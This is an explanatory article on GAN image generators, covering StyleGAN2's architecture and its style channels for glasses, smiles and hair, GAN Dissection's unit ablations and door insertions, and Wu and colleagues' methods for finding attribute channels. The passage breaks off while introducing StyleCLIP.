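# Disentangled channels in GANs: what StyleGAN's controls for glasses, smiles and lighting show about learned world models

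## How does a GAN make a picture, and where can its output be adjusted?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, uses two neural networks to produce new images resembling those in a given collection. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the collection. During training, the discriminator learns to distinguish the collection's images from generated ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for the collection's. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced this method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police.

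StyleGAN, a GAN design from the chip company NVIDIA, produces 1,024-by-1,024-pixel portraits of people who do not exist. In November 2020, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman reported in *StyleSpace Analysis* that its second version, StyleGAN2, contains single internal numbers that each control something a person can name. One puts eyeglasses on a face, and another changes the smile. In a model trained on bedroom pictures, one turns on a lamp. Adjusting one of these numbers leaves most of the rest of the picture unchanged. StyleGAN2 learned these controls even though its training photographs had no labels for glasses, smiles or lamps.

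GANs no longer lead in image generation, but they are still used where speed or fine control matters, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). The channels that Wu and colleagues described are also still in use. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) applies the same kind of search to find channels that open and close the mouths and eyes of generated monkeys.

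### Adversarial training

The two networks share one objective, which the discriminator D maximises and the generator G minimises:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a photograph from the collection, z is a random vector, D(x) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to x being a photograph, and 𝔼 is an average. The first term grows when D assigns high probabilities to photographs, and the second grows when D assigns low probabilities to generated images. Training alternates between a step on the discriminator's weights that raises V and a step on the generator's weights that lowers it, over millions of images.

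The generator G is updated using gradients passed back through the discriminator D. Differentiating D gives the small change to each pixel of a generated image that would most increase the probability D assigns to the image being real, and differentiating G gives the weight changes that would produce those pixel changes. The generator never receives photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be a statistical advantage, since pieces of the training images are not copied directly into the generator's weights. They also found that log(1 − D(G(z))) gives too weak a signal early in training, when the fakes are poor and D confidently rejects them, so they recommended maximising log D(G(z)) instead. StyleGAN2 uses this version.

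What would a perfect generator look like by this standard? For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where p_g is the distribution of generated images. Putting D* back into the objective leaves −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. So the generator reaches the minimum only when its images follow exactly the distribution of the photographs, at which point the best discriminator outputs one half for everything.

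This condition is demanding because glasses, for example, have to appear as often as they do in the photographs, on the same mix of ages, under the same lighting and with the same sorts of background. But it applies only to finished images, which are arrays of pixel values, and no term of the objective refers to objects, attributes, distance or light.

The training objective also doesn't constrain how the generator maps z to a picture. Suppose a generator meets the objective perfectly, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution. If a fixed rotation is applied to z before it is fed in, the distribution of z stays the same, and so does the distribution of images, but each coordinate of the input now does something different. The objective is therefore met equally well by a generator with one number for eyeglasses and by one in which every number mixes eyeglasses with age and wall colour.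 If trained networks tend to be of the first kind, the cause must be something other than the objective, for example the architecture.

The theorem also assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and neither is true in real training. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the classical conditions for convergence to a global solution fail when the generator and discriminator are neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues described one way training can go wrong, the "Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many values of z to the same image and its output loses variety. A trained GAN matches its training photographs approximately, with no guarantee of how closely.

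### One face, from random numbers to pixels

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced the first StyleGAN, and *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) revised it into StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 generates a face as follows.

StyleGAN starts with z, a vector of 512 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A mapping network of eight fully connected layers converts z into another 512-number vector, w. The distribution of z is fixed, but training can shape the distribution of w. The designers expected this freedom to let separate properties of a face line up with separate directions in w.

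In older GANs, the random vector enters the first layer of the network that draws the picture. StyleGAN's drawing network, called the synthesis network, instead starts every face from the same learned block of numbers, which consists of 512 feature maps, each a 4 by 4 grid. A feature map records how strongly some learned pattern is present at each position in the picture. Convolution layers compute new feature maps from old ones, and each new value is a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood in all the old maps. Between layers, the grid doubles in width and height, from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8 and so on up to 1,024 by 1,024.

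The only things that make one face differ from another are the adjustments to these convolutions and some added noise. For each layer, a separate learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns w into a list of numbers called styles, one for each feature map entering the layer. Each style s_i multiplies all the convolution weights that read from feature map i:

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$$

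The notation is unlucky, since w_ijk here is a convolution weight and has nothing to do with the vector w. The index i runs over incoming feature maps, j over outgoing ones, and k over positions in the small neighbourhood. Multiplying the weights by s_i has the same effect as multiplying the whole of feature map i by s_i. A second step, demodulation, then rescales the weights belonging to each outgoing map:

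$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Its purpose is to stop a large style from inflating everything downstream.

Suppose the two steps are applied to a layer with only two incoming feature maps, each with a single weight of 1. With styles of 1 and 1, the final weights are 0.71 and 0.71. With styles of 3 and 1, they become 0.95 and 0.32, so the second map loses influence although its style is unchanged. With styles of 3 and 3, they are 0.71 and 0.71 again. Only the proportions among a layer's styles matter, so raising one style lowers the final weights of the other maps, though usually only slightly in a real layer with 512 incoming maps.

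The first StyleGAN instead normalised the feature maps themselves and gave each map two style numbers, a scale and an offset. Karras and colleagues traced a recurring blemish in its pictures, shaped like a water droplet, to that normalisation. The revised network uses only one style number per map, which makes it simpler to study.

After each convolution, the network adds noise, a fresh grid of random values with one value per pixel. Karras and colleagues tested the original StyleGAN by drawing new noise 100 times while holding everything else fixed. Individual hairs, outlines, reflections in the eyes and parts of the background moved, while identity and pose stayed the same. Without any noise, the pictures had a featureless, painted look. For other subjects, the effect of noise was less confined to such details. In a generator of cats, it affected the position of the paws.

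At each of the nine resolutions, another small convolution, with its own styles but no demodulation, converts the current feature maps into red, green and blue values. The network enlarges these nine partial pictures to full size and adds them together to produce the face. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, write the whole process as w = f(z) followed by x = g(w, n), where n is the noise.

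### Where a person can reach in

Researchers can change the picture by editing the random input z or the mapped vector w, which have 512 numbers each. They call the corresponding spaces Z and W. A change to w reaches every layer at once.

Giving different layers different values of w allows a wider range of adjustments. Karras and colleagues did this to mix two faces. When the coarsest grids (4×4 and 8×8) used face B's w and the rest used face A's, the result had B's pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. The middle grids controlled smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest grids mainly controlled the colour scheme. In pictures of bedrooms, the coarse layers set the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers the furniture, and the fine layers the colours and materials. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) named the extended space W+. For a 1,024-pixel image, a point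 in W+ consists of 18 vectors of 512 numbers, or 9,216 numbers in all.

Wu and colleagues went one step further down, to the styles themselves. They named the space of all style numbers StyleSpace, or S. In the 1,024-pixel face model it has 9,088 dimensions, and the supplement to their paper lists how many styles each layer has:

| Grid size | Styles that scale feature maps | Styles for colour conversion |
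|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 512 |
| 8, 16, 32 and 64 (each) | 1,024 | 512 |
| 128 | 768 | 256 |
| 256 | 384 | 128 |
| 512 | 192 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 96 | 32 |
| Total | 6,048 | 3,040 |

Models with smaller output use only the upper rows of the table, so a bedroom generator with 128-pixel output has 5,376 styles on feature maps. When Wu and colleagues perturbed the colour-conversion styles, only colours changed. The controls for features such as glasses are among the 6,048 feature-map styles.

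A style channel is one coordinate of StyleSpace, identified by a layer and a channel number. People sometimes loosely call it a neuron, but a neuron usually means a unit that computes a value from its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. A feature map on a 64 by 64 grid has 4,096 such values, and a style channel multiplies all of them by the same number. The name "style" comes from earlier work on transferring the style of one image to another, which found that statistics taken over a whole feature map capture style, while the values at particular positions capture content. Scaling a whole map can still have a local effect. If the map's pattern is present only around the eyes, the picture changes mainly there.

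W+ and S are nearly the same size, but S allows finer adjustments. Each number in W+ affects every style in a layer through the affine map, while each number in S scales only one feature map.

### In what sense there is a bottleneck

A finished face has more than three million colour values, but apart from the noise, everything specific to it has passed through a bottleneck, the 512 numbers of w. StyleSpace comes after w and is wider, but it holds no additional information because w determines all 9,088 styles. The style vectors that the network produces on its own lie on a flat surface of at most 512 dimensions inside a 9,088-dimensional space.

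Turning up one channel means changing one style while holding the other 9,087 fixed. Because a change in w moves many styles together, this usually creates a combination that no value of w would produce. The training objective does not ensure that such a combination gives a sensible picture. Training may have helped by including some mismatched combinations, since for a share of the images the network switches from one w to another partway through the layers. But that mismatch is far milder than changing one number alone, and it took experiments to show that the results often look natural.

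The noise inputs contain far more values than w. The face model's 17 noise grids add up to about 2.8 million random values per image, which could in principle carry a good deal of the image. When Karras and colleagues searched for the inputs that reproduce a given picture, they had to add a penalty to keep the noise grids from storing a coherent signal. During ordinary generation, the noise is random and independent from pixel to pixel, so it can't coordinate something as large as a pose. Features of that kind still have to pass through the bottleneck.

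The generator turns codes into pictures but has no part that takes in a photograph, so editing a real one requires inversion, a search for the code that reproduces it. Karras and colleagues could recover StyleGAN2's own pictures almost perfectly from W, but their reconstructions of real photographs visibly differed from the originals. Wu and colleagues got closer reconstructions but less natural-looking edits as they searched in wider spaces, going from W to W+ to S. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still lists inversion among the main limits on using these channels for real photographs.

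### The photographs, and what "unsupervised" means

The face model learned from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. According to the documentation in NVIDIA's *ffhq dataset*, the set has good coverage of eyeglasses, sunglasses and hats, but inherits Flickr's biases. Software used the facial landmarks in each photograph to align and crop it, so eyes and mouths sit in roughly the same place throughout. Paid workers then removed the occasional statue or painting.

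The bedrooms and cars come from *LSUN*, a much larger collection. To build it, Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) gathered candidates for each category through image searches, had workers answer yes or no for a small sample, trained a classifier on the answers, and repeated the process on the images it could not classify confidently. Each category ended up with around a million images or more, about 90 per cent of them correctly sorted. The instructions excluded cartoons and computer graphics, as well as trucks and buses from the car category. StyleGAN2's car model used 893,000 of these images.

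Training was unsupervised in the sense that neither the generator nor the discriminator received labels for any attribute, such as which faces wore glasses or which lamps were lit. But people had chosen each set of pictures to show one kind of thing, and for faces they had also standardized the framing. These choices removed much of the variation before training began, and most of the variation that remained was of a kind people have words for.

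Researchers use labels again after training, when they look for channels. Wu and colleagues used classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, to pick out generated faces that were smiling or grey-haired, and then checked which styles were unusual in those faces. For bedrooms and cars, they used a network that divides an image into regions such as bed or wheel. The labels help researchers find and name channels that training had already produced, without changing the generator's weights. However, a channel for something nobody labelled is easy to miss.

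Bhattad and colleagues use the word "knows" without quotation marks in their title but with them in the text, and the hesitation is understandable. A generator that matches photographs of bedrooms has to make glowing lamps and brightened walls occur together. It might do so because something inside it corresponds to a lamp giving off light, or because it has learned which pixels tend to appear together. Finding a number that turns on the lamp does not settle which explanation is right, so it leaves open whether a network trained only on pictures has learned something about how the world works.

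## What happens when units for trees and doors are switched on or off?

Researchers were looking for objects inside image generators well before StyleGAN. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) trained a GAN called DCGAN on about 350,000 faces cropped from web photographs. They collected random vectors that produced men with glasses, men without glasses and women without glasses, and averaged three vectors of each kind. They then subtracted the average for men without glasses from the average for men with glasses, and added the average for women without glasses. The generator turned the result into a woman with glasses. The same arithmetic on pixels gave only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces.

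Adding glasses shifts the input vector in roughly the same way for women as for men. But the shift can change every number in the vector, so the experiment doesn't show that any one number stands for glasses. The experiment also had to use averaged vectors, because sums of single vectors gave unstable results.

In another experiment, Radford and colleagues drew boxes around 52 windows in 150 generated bedrooms and trained a simple classifier to predict from a late layer's feature maps which positions lay on a window. They then deleted all 200 maps that raised the classifier's window prediction. New bedrooms mostly had no windows, often showing a door or a mirror instead, but the image quality got worse. Because they deleted the maps together, the experiment couldn't show which ones had produced the windows.

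### Matching units to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made the search systematic in *GAN Dissection*. They studied versions of Progressive GAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, trained on churches, bedrooms, kitchens and other scenes from LSUN. This older design has no styles, and a unit is one of its feature maps. The fourth layer, where they did much of their work, has 512 units, each an 8 by 8 grid covering a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

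The later layers generate the whole picture from the fourth layer's output, so if the picture has a tree, that output must contain the information for it. Bau and colleagues asked how the layer holds that information, and in particular whether a few units carry most of it.

To find candidates, they enlarged each unit's map to the size of the picture and marked the region where its values exceeded a threshold. A segmentation network, trained on scenes that people had labelled, marked the regions of the same picture that showed trees, tables and several hundred other things. The score for a unit u and a class c is the intersection over union, or IoU:

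$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cup S_c|}$$

Here A_u is the unit's region, S_c is the class's region, and the averages are taken over many generated pictures. The score is 1 when the two regions match perfectly. The threshold is chosen to make the unit's region as informative as possible about the class.

*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the church model, unit 157 matches trees with an IoU of 0.32, unit 14 matches grass with 0.25, and unit 43 matches domes with 0.07. These are loose matches, since two regions of equal size share a little under half their area at an IoU of 0.32 and about 13 per cent at 0.07. Part of the reason must be the coarse grid, since each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels and cannot follow the outline of a dome. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a class if its IoU was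 above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy above 0.75. By this rule, the church model's fourth layer had units for seven kinds of object, thirteen object parts and two materials.

The closer matches are more impressive. In a dining-room generator, a unit with an IoU of 0.34 picked out tables that varied in colour, material, shape, viewing angle and amount of clutter. Bau and colleagues found nothing obvious that these regions had in common except being tables. Writers on AI alignment have since used the church model's tree units in arguments about whether different learners find the same concepts.

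To test how much of a layer people can interpret, Bau and colleagues showed workers the pictures that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in the fourth layer of a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the workers' labels agreed on one word. The automatic method gave confident labels to 154 of these, and raters accepted 149. It missed some real patterns, such as the white bars of letterboxed images, because the segmentation network had no label for them. The workers' labels for the other 311 units, about 60 per cent of the layer, didn't reach that level of agreement.

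Object units are also concentrated in certain layers. In the living-room model, the first layer had only two units that matched anything, both for the ceiling, while the fourth had 86 for objects and 149 for object parts. By the tenth layer, materials, edges and colours dominated.

A list of a GAN's units can also miss some of what appears in the training photographs. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) found that Progressive GAN models of churches and bedrooms left out some kinds of things altogether, including large human figures, rather than drawing them badly.

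### From matching to causing

A unit could be active wherever there are trees without helping to draw them. To test whether units affect what is drawn, Bau and colleagues changed them partway through the computation, then ran the later layers to produce the image. They ablated a unit by setting it to zero, and inserted it by setting it to a high value, its average at places where the class is present. Unlike a change to a style channel, these changes can be limited to chosen positions.

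They defined the average causal effect of a set of units U on a class c as

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where x_i is the picture with the units inserted, x_a is the picture with them ablated, and s_c is 1 where the segmentation network finds the class and 0 elsewhere. The average runs over random vectors z and positions P.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trees normally cover 20 per cent of the tested positions, 60 per cent after a set of units is inserted, and 8 per cent after it is ablated. The effect is 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52. Bau and colleagues divide this by the class's normal coverage so that they can compare rare and common classes, which gives 0.52 / 0.20 = 2.6. Suppose another set of units is active at every tree but contributes almost nothing to drawing them, so that trees cover 21 per cent after insertion and 19 per cent after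 ablation. Its effect is 0.02, or 0.1 after division, however well it matches trees.

In the first case, most of the 0.52 comes from insertion. Ablating the units reduces trees only from 20 per cent to 8 per cent, so two fifths of them remain. A set of units can therefore score highly without being necessary for all the trees in ordinary pictures.

Objects tended to depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues looked for sets of units to intervene on. They could not try every set, because there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Instead, they gave each unit an intervention strength between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to adjust the strengths to raise the causal effect, with a penalty to keep the total intervention small. Then they kept the 20 units with the highest strengths. They fixed the number at 20 to compare classes and models on equal terms, so it does not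 measure how many units an object needs. In the living-room model, 65 units matched sofas.

### What disappears and what stays

In a follow-up study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off the 20 units in the church model that best matched trees. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent, while the buildings stayed the same. That is a large effect for 4 per cent of a layer's units, but almost half of the tree area remained.

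When switching off the tree units removed a tree, the new picture often showed the walls and windows of the building behind it. Bau and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the generator computes details of the scene that the tree then covers. That may be right, but the ablation happens at the fourth layer, on an 8 by 8 grid, and later layers add all the finer detail. Those layers might have drawn the hidden window only after the tree signal was gone, by continuing the wall on either side. In that case, the fourth layer need only have held a rough indication that the building continued there.

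Some objects were much harder to remove than others. In conference rooms, ablating 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. *GAN Dissection* hypothesizes that an object is hard to remove when the generator hasn't learned to produce the scene without it. For example, conference rooms always have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows.

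Redundancy would also explain these results. If a bedroom generator draws windows with 60 units, removing 20 will not be enough, whether or not building codes require bedrooms to have windows. The 2020 paper's kitchen model provides some evidence of this overlap. One unit predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, yet some pictures had large windows while the unit was inactive. Both explanations could be true, since something present in every training picture may well be spread over more units.

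### Repairing pictures

Ablation can also remove flaws. In about ten minutes, Bau and colleagues looked through the pictures that most strongly activated each fourth-layer unit of a bedroom generator and marked 20 units whose pictures had visible flaws. Setting those units to zero removed the flaws and left the rest of the pictures unchanged.

They measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when the two are more alike. It also served as a check on the whole method, because they repeated the ablation with 20 units picked at random:

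| Change to the generator | FID | How often people preferred the changed picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artefact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Removing random units made no difference, so the gain came from removing those particular units. *On the Units of GANs* gives different figures for this comparison, with FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11 and a preference of 79.0 per cent, but the pattern is the same. Both results come from pictures chosen because they strongly activated the faulty units. They show that bad pictures can be repaired, but the gain for an average picture would presumably be smaller.

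### A door on a wall, but not in the sky

In the best-known experiment in *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tried to add doors to the church model's images by setting 20 door units to their door values at a single position of the 8 by 8 grid. A door usually appeared in plausible positions on a building, such as where there was already a window. The units and values were the same every time, but each door had an orientation, size, material and style that suited its building. An existing door could become larger. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

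The 2020 paper repeated the test at every position in 10,000 pictures, with a slightly different choice of units and values. Doors were again easy to add to buildings, especially where there was already a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

Bau and colleagues traced how the added signal changed through the later layers. The change at the fourth layer was the same everywhere, but near a building it grew into a large change in the final feature maps, while near trees and sky its effect was smaller. They wrote that the later layers can suppress the door, but listed how this happens among the questions they could not answer.

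While searching for door units, the researchers skipped positions where no door would appear even if all 512 units were set to their door values. They expected most of the sky to be like this. If it is, whatever prevents a door there must come from neighbouring positions, whose values later convolutions combine with those at the position itself. Setting all 512 units would already have replaced any "sky" value at that position.

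One reading of this behaviour is that the generator has something like a rule that doors belong in buildings, and applies it to buildings it has never drawn before. This fits the 2020 paper's references to "the structure of the knowledge that the network has learned" and to a computational structure that prevents nonsense such as a door in the sky. The door's style also matches the building's, which supports this reading, since a stored picture of a door pasted onto the wall would not adapt to the building.

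The other reading is that the generator has learned which patterns occur together. Church photographs show doors surrounded by stone and brick, and hardly ever by clouds, so the discriminator could easily spot a door in the sky as fake. Training would then favour later layers that produce a door only when a door signal and a wall signal arrive together. A weighted sum followed by a cut-off is enough to do this. If each signal contributes 1 and the cut-off is 1.5, a door signal surrounded by sky produces nothing. This calculation doesn't represent what a door is for, or that a wall holds it up.

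The door experiment cannot distinguish between these readings, because both predict doors on walls and none in the sky. It shows what causes what inside the network, but not whether the network has also captured causes in the world. A better test would use cases where a door makes physical sense but the surroundings are unusual, such as a door in a treehouse.

Later work on how generators store such rules fits the co-occurrence reading somewhat better. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) recounts that the failed attempts to add doors led Bau and colleagues to suppose that a generator contains rules learned from the data, and to try changing them. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) treats a layer as an associative memory. At a given position, the layer's weights W map an incoming pattern k, the key, to an outgoing pattern v,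 the value, so that v ≈ Wk. Changing W so that the key for a tower top gives the value for a treetop produced churches with trees growing out of their towers.

At least some of the generator's rules about where objects appear can therefore be changed by editing a single association between patterns. If the generator also represented why trees grow from the ground, that representation did not prevent it from generating images of trees growing out of stone.

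## Which StyleGAN2 channels control glasses, smiles and other attributes?

Bau and colleagues changed 20 units at a time to add or remove an object in Progressive GAN's pictures. StyleGAN2 allows smaller changes, because each style number rescales one feature map across the whole picture. A single number might therefore control a single attribute. The face model has 6,048 of these numbers for its feature maps, too many to test by hand on enough faces to be sure what each one does, so Wu and colleagues devised two ways to shorten the list. The region search starts from a part of the picture, such as the mouth, and finds the channels that act mainly there. The example search starts from pictures that share an attribute, such as grey hair, and finds the channels whose values are unusual in those pictures.

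### The region search

Changing one channel of a generated face slightly alters some parts of the picture and leaves others as they were. The channel's gradient map, calculated by backpropagation, shows the size of this response everywhere in the picture. Wu and colleagues computed these maps on a coarse 32-by-32 grid to save time. They used a segmentation network to divide the same picture into hair, mouth, clothes and so on, and gave each grid cell the label that covered most of it.

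To compare a gradient map with a region, they kept only the cells where the channel acts most strongly, and kept as many as the region has. If the hair covers 200 cells, they kept the strongest 200, and if the mouth covers 20, the strongest 20. The overlap coefficient for channel u and region c, in the picture with styles s, is

$$OC^s_{u,c} = \frac{|(G^s_u > t^s_{u,c}) \cap M^s_c|}{|M^s_c|^d}$$

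where G is the gradient map, t is the cut-off that leaves the right number of cells, M is the region, and the bars count cells. With d = 1, this would simply be the share of the region that the channel's strongest cells cover. Wu and colleagues set d = 2, which divides that share by the size of the region once more. Their reason was that a large overlap between two small areas indicates a precisely local effect.

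The formula strongly favours small regions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel's strongest 200 cells include 150 hair cells. Its score for hair is 150/200² = 0.00375. If its strongest 20 cells include 10 mouth cells, its score for the mouth is much higher, at 10/20² = 0.025. Even 2 mouth cells among the strongest 20 would give the mouth a higher score than hair, at 0.005. This probably does little harm in practice, because a channel that acts on hair should have its strongest cells in the hair and score zero for the mouth.

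A match in one picture could be luck, so they repeated the comparison on 1,000 pictures and recorded which region scored highest in each. They counted a channel as local if the same region won in most pictures and the runner-up won no more than half as often. Wu and colleagues report these totals for their three models:

| Model | Feature-map channels | Local channels | Share | Regions with the most local channels |
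|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% | Clothes (35%), hair (21%) |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% | Bed (28%), paintings (28%) |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% | Windows (33%), wheels (27%) |

The shares can also reflect differences in the photographs and segmentation networks, so they aren't a reliable ranking of how well each generator has separated its subject into parts. The face photographs were all aligned before training, so a feature map that acts on the mouth can act in the same place every time, whereas a bed can be anywhere in the frame. Faces also had a different segmentation network from bedrooms and cars, and a channel can only count as local to a region that the network labels.

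Most local channels are in the middle layers, with hardly any in the early or late ones. In the face model, about 650 local channels control clothes and only about 26 control the eyes, so the regions people look at first in a portrait don't necessarily have the most channels.

A local channel doesn't necessarily have an effect that a person could name. Wu and colleagues looked at the most local channels for each of nine regions of the face and counted those whose effect seemed meaningful to them. They counted 37 of 45 (82 per cent) among the top 5 per region, 62 of 90 (69 per cent) among the top 10, and 103 of 180 (57 per cent) among the top 20. Those 180 are just under a tenth of the 1,871 local channels, and the share may well be lower among the rest. Wu and colleagues describe the counts as subjective and note that some of these channels do similar things, such as changing the size of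 the lips.

But the good channels are very specific. Four channels for the ear region separately control whether the ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. In the car model, different channels change the grille, headlights, hubcaps and body colour.

### The example search

Turning hair grey requires a channel for that attribute, and knowing which channels act on hair still leaves a few hundred candidates. The example search compares the styles of grey-haired faces with those of generated faces in general.

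For each channel, Wu and colleagues took the mean μᵖ and standard deviation σᵖ of its style over the whole population of generated faces. They then expressed each example's style s as a normalised difference from the population:

$$\delta = \frac{s - \mu^p}{\sigma^p}$$

A value of 2 means that the style is two standard deviations above average. If μᵉ is the mean of these differences over the examples and σᵉ is their standard deviation, the channel's relevance is

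$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu^e_u|}{\sigma^e_u}$$

Here is the calculation for four smiling faces and two invented channels, each with a population mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2:

| | Styles in the four faces | Normalised differences | Mean | Spread | Relevance θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 12, 14, 14, 16 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 |
| Channel B | 8, 12, 16, 20 | −1, 1, 3, 5 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.9 |

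Channels A and B both average two standard deviations above their usual values in the smiling faces. But A is high in all of them, while B ranges from below average to far above it. Perhaps B controls hair length, and the sample happened to include two people with very long hair. Dividing each channel's average deviation by its spread across the smiling faces ranks A well above B.

The division doesn't help when two attributes nearly always occur together. If every face with lipstick in the sample is a woman's, a channel for gender will also have consistently unusual values and could rank as high as the channel for lipstick. The ratio measures only which styles accompany an attribute, much as the overlap scores in *GAN Dissection* measured which units were active at trees. Wu and colleagues therefore used it to rank candidates, then changed each of the top 30 channels and looked at the resulting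 pictures.

They removed 14 of CelebA's 40 attributes. Nine, including baldness and moustaches, were too rare in the generated faces. Two, "attractive" and "heavy make-up", were too subjective, and three, such as "mouth slightly open", described an intermediate or very common state. For each of the remaining 26, they used classifiers trained on CelebA's labels to pick out 1,000 generated faces that strongly showed it.

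Sixteen of the 26 attributes had at least one channel that controlled them on its own. For 14 of the 16, the top-ranked channel did this. For sideburns it was the second-ranked channel, and for hats it was the seventh.

Most users could not collect a thousand examples, so Wu and colleagues also tried random sets of 10, 20 and 30 for smiles, sideburns and grey hair. They counted a search as successful if the top five channels included one they had already verified. Using more examples and combining the two searches both raised the success rate. When they considered only channels local to the right region, such as the mouth for smiles, searches with 20 examples succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time.

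Limiting the search makes it easier but can't alone explain such a rate. The mouth has about 116 local channels, so five of them picked at random would include the smile channel about 4 per cent of the time. By contrast, InterFaceGAN, an earlier method that looks for a direction in W, needs about 10,000 examples with the attribute and 10,000 without.

### The channels for glasses, smiles and hair

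Wu and colleagues list every channel they verified in the face model. The table below gives some of them, with each layer's grid size. Layer numbers start at 0 and include the colour-conversion layers.

| Attribute | Channels (layer, channel) | Grid size |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | (3,288), (2,175), (3,120), (2,97) | 8 |
| Smile | (6,501) | 16 |
| Gender | (9,6) | 32 |
| Goatee | (9,421) | 32 |
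| Double chin | (9,132) | 32 |
| Grey hair | (11,286) | 64 |
| Black or blond hair | (12,479) | 64 |
| Sideburns | (12,237) | 64 |
| Lipstick | (15,45) | 128 |

This order makes sense, since glasses add an object to the face and come from coarse layers, while lipstick changes the colour of a small area and comes from a fine one. It also agrees with the style-mixing experiment of Karras and colleagues, in which eyeglasses came from whichever face supplied the coarsest styles. The region search found hardly any local channels in the early layers, so it would probably have missed the glasses channels.

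Some attributes have several channels. Wavy hair has five, bangs have eight, and a suit and tie have four. Wu and colleagues found that each of the channels for bangs and receding hairlines produced a different hairstyle. They don't say whether the four eyeglasses channels differ in the same way, so these might control different kinds of glasses or largely duplicate one another.

In other cases, one channel matches several labels. CelebA labels black hair and blond hair as separate attributes, but channel (12,479) ranks first for both because it controls how dark or light the hair is. The relevance score ignores the sign of the difference, so a channel can rank highly whether its value is unusually high or unusually low.

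Similarly, three of the four channels for receding hairlines are also on the list for bangs. That would make sense if moving them one way brings hair down over the forehead and moving them the other way uncovers it. Without duplicates, the full list contains 33 channels, about half a per cent of the 6,048.

Ten attributes had no single-channel control: brown hair, straight hair, bushy eyebrows, arched eyebrows, a large nose, large lips, high cheekbones, bags under the eyes, "chubby" and "young". Wu and colleagues point out that these are correlated with other attributes in the training photographs. High cheekbones are correlated with smiling, for instance, and bags under the eyes with eye size. "Young" combines several attributes, some of which have their own channels, including wrinkles, glasses and grey hair.

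Correlation may be only part of the explanation for brown hair. If a channel controls hair colour on a scale from black to blond, brown is somewhere in the middle, so brown-haired faces will have ordinary values on that channel. The example search looks for unusual values, so it would miss the channel even though setting it to a middle value might give brown hair.

Eyebrows are clearer evidence that the example search can miss channels. It found none for arched or bushy eyebrows, but the region search found one for each, (9,30) and (12,325). Wu and colleagues call these failures of the example search. The count of ten therefore includes every attribute for which the example search found nothing, and the number that truly lack a single channel is probably smaller. The count of sixteen is also inexact, because it includes earrings, whose channel Wu and colleagues mark as entangled with gender.

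Both counts depend on the researchers' judgement as well as on the labels used to train the classifiers and segmentation networks. The researchers chose which attributes to keep and decided by eye whether a channel controlled one, so they may have seen a clear attribute where other people would not.

### From a phrase to a set of channels

Both searches need either labelled regions or example pictures. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a written phrase instead. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. CLIP turns images and sentences into vectors, and training makes an image's vector similar to the vector of its text.

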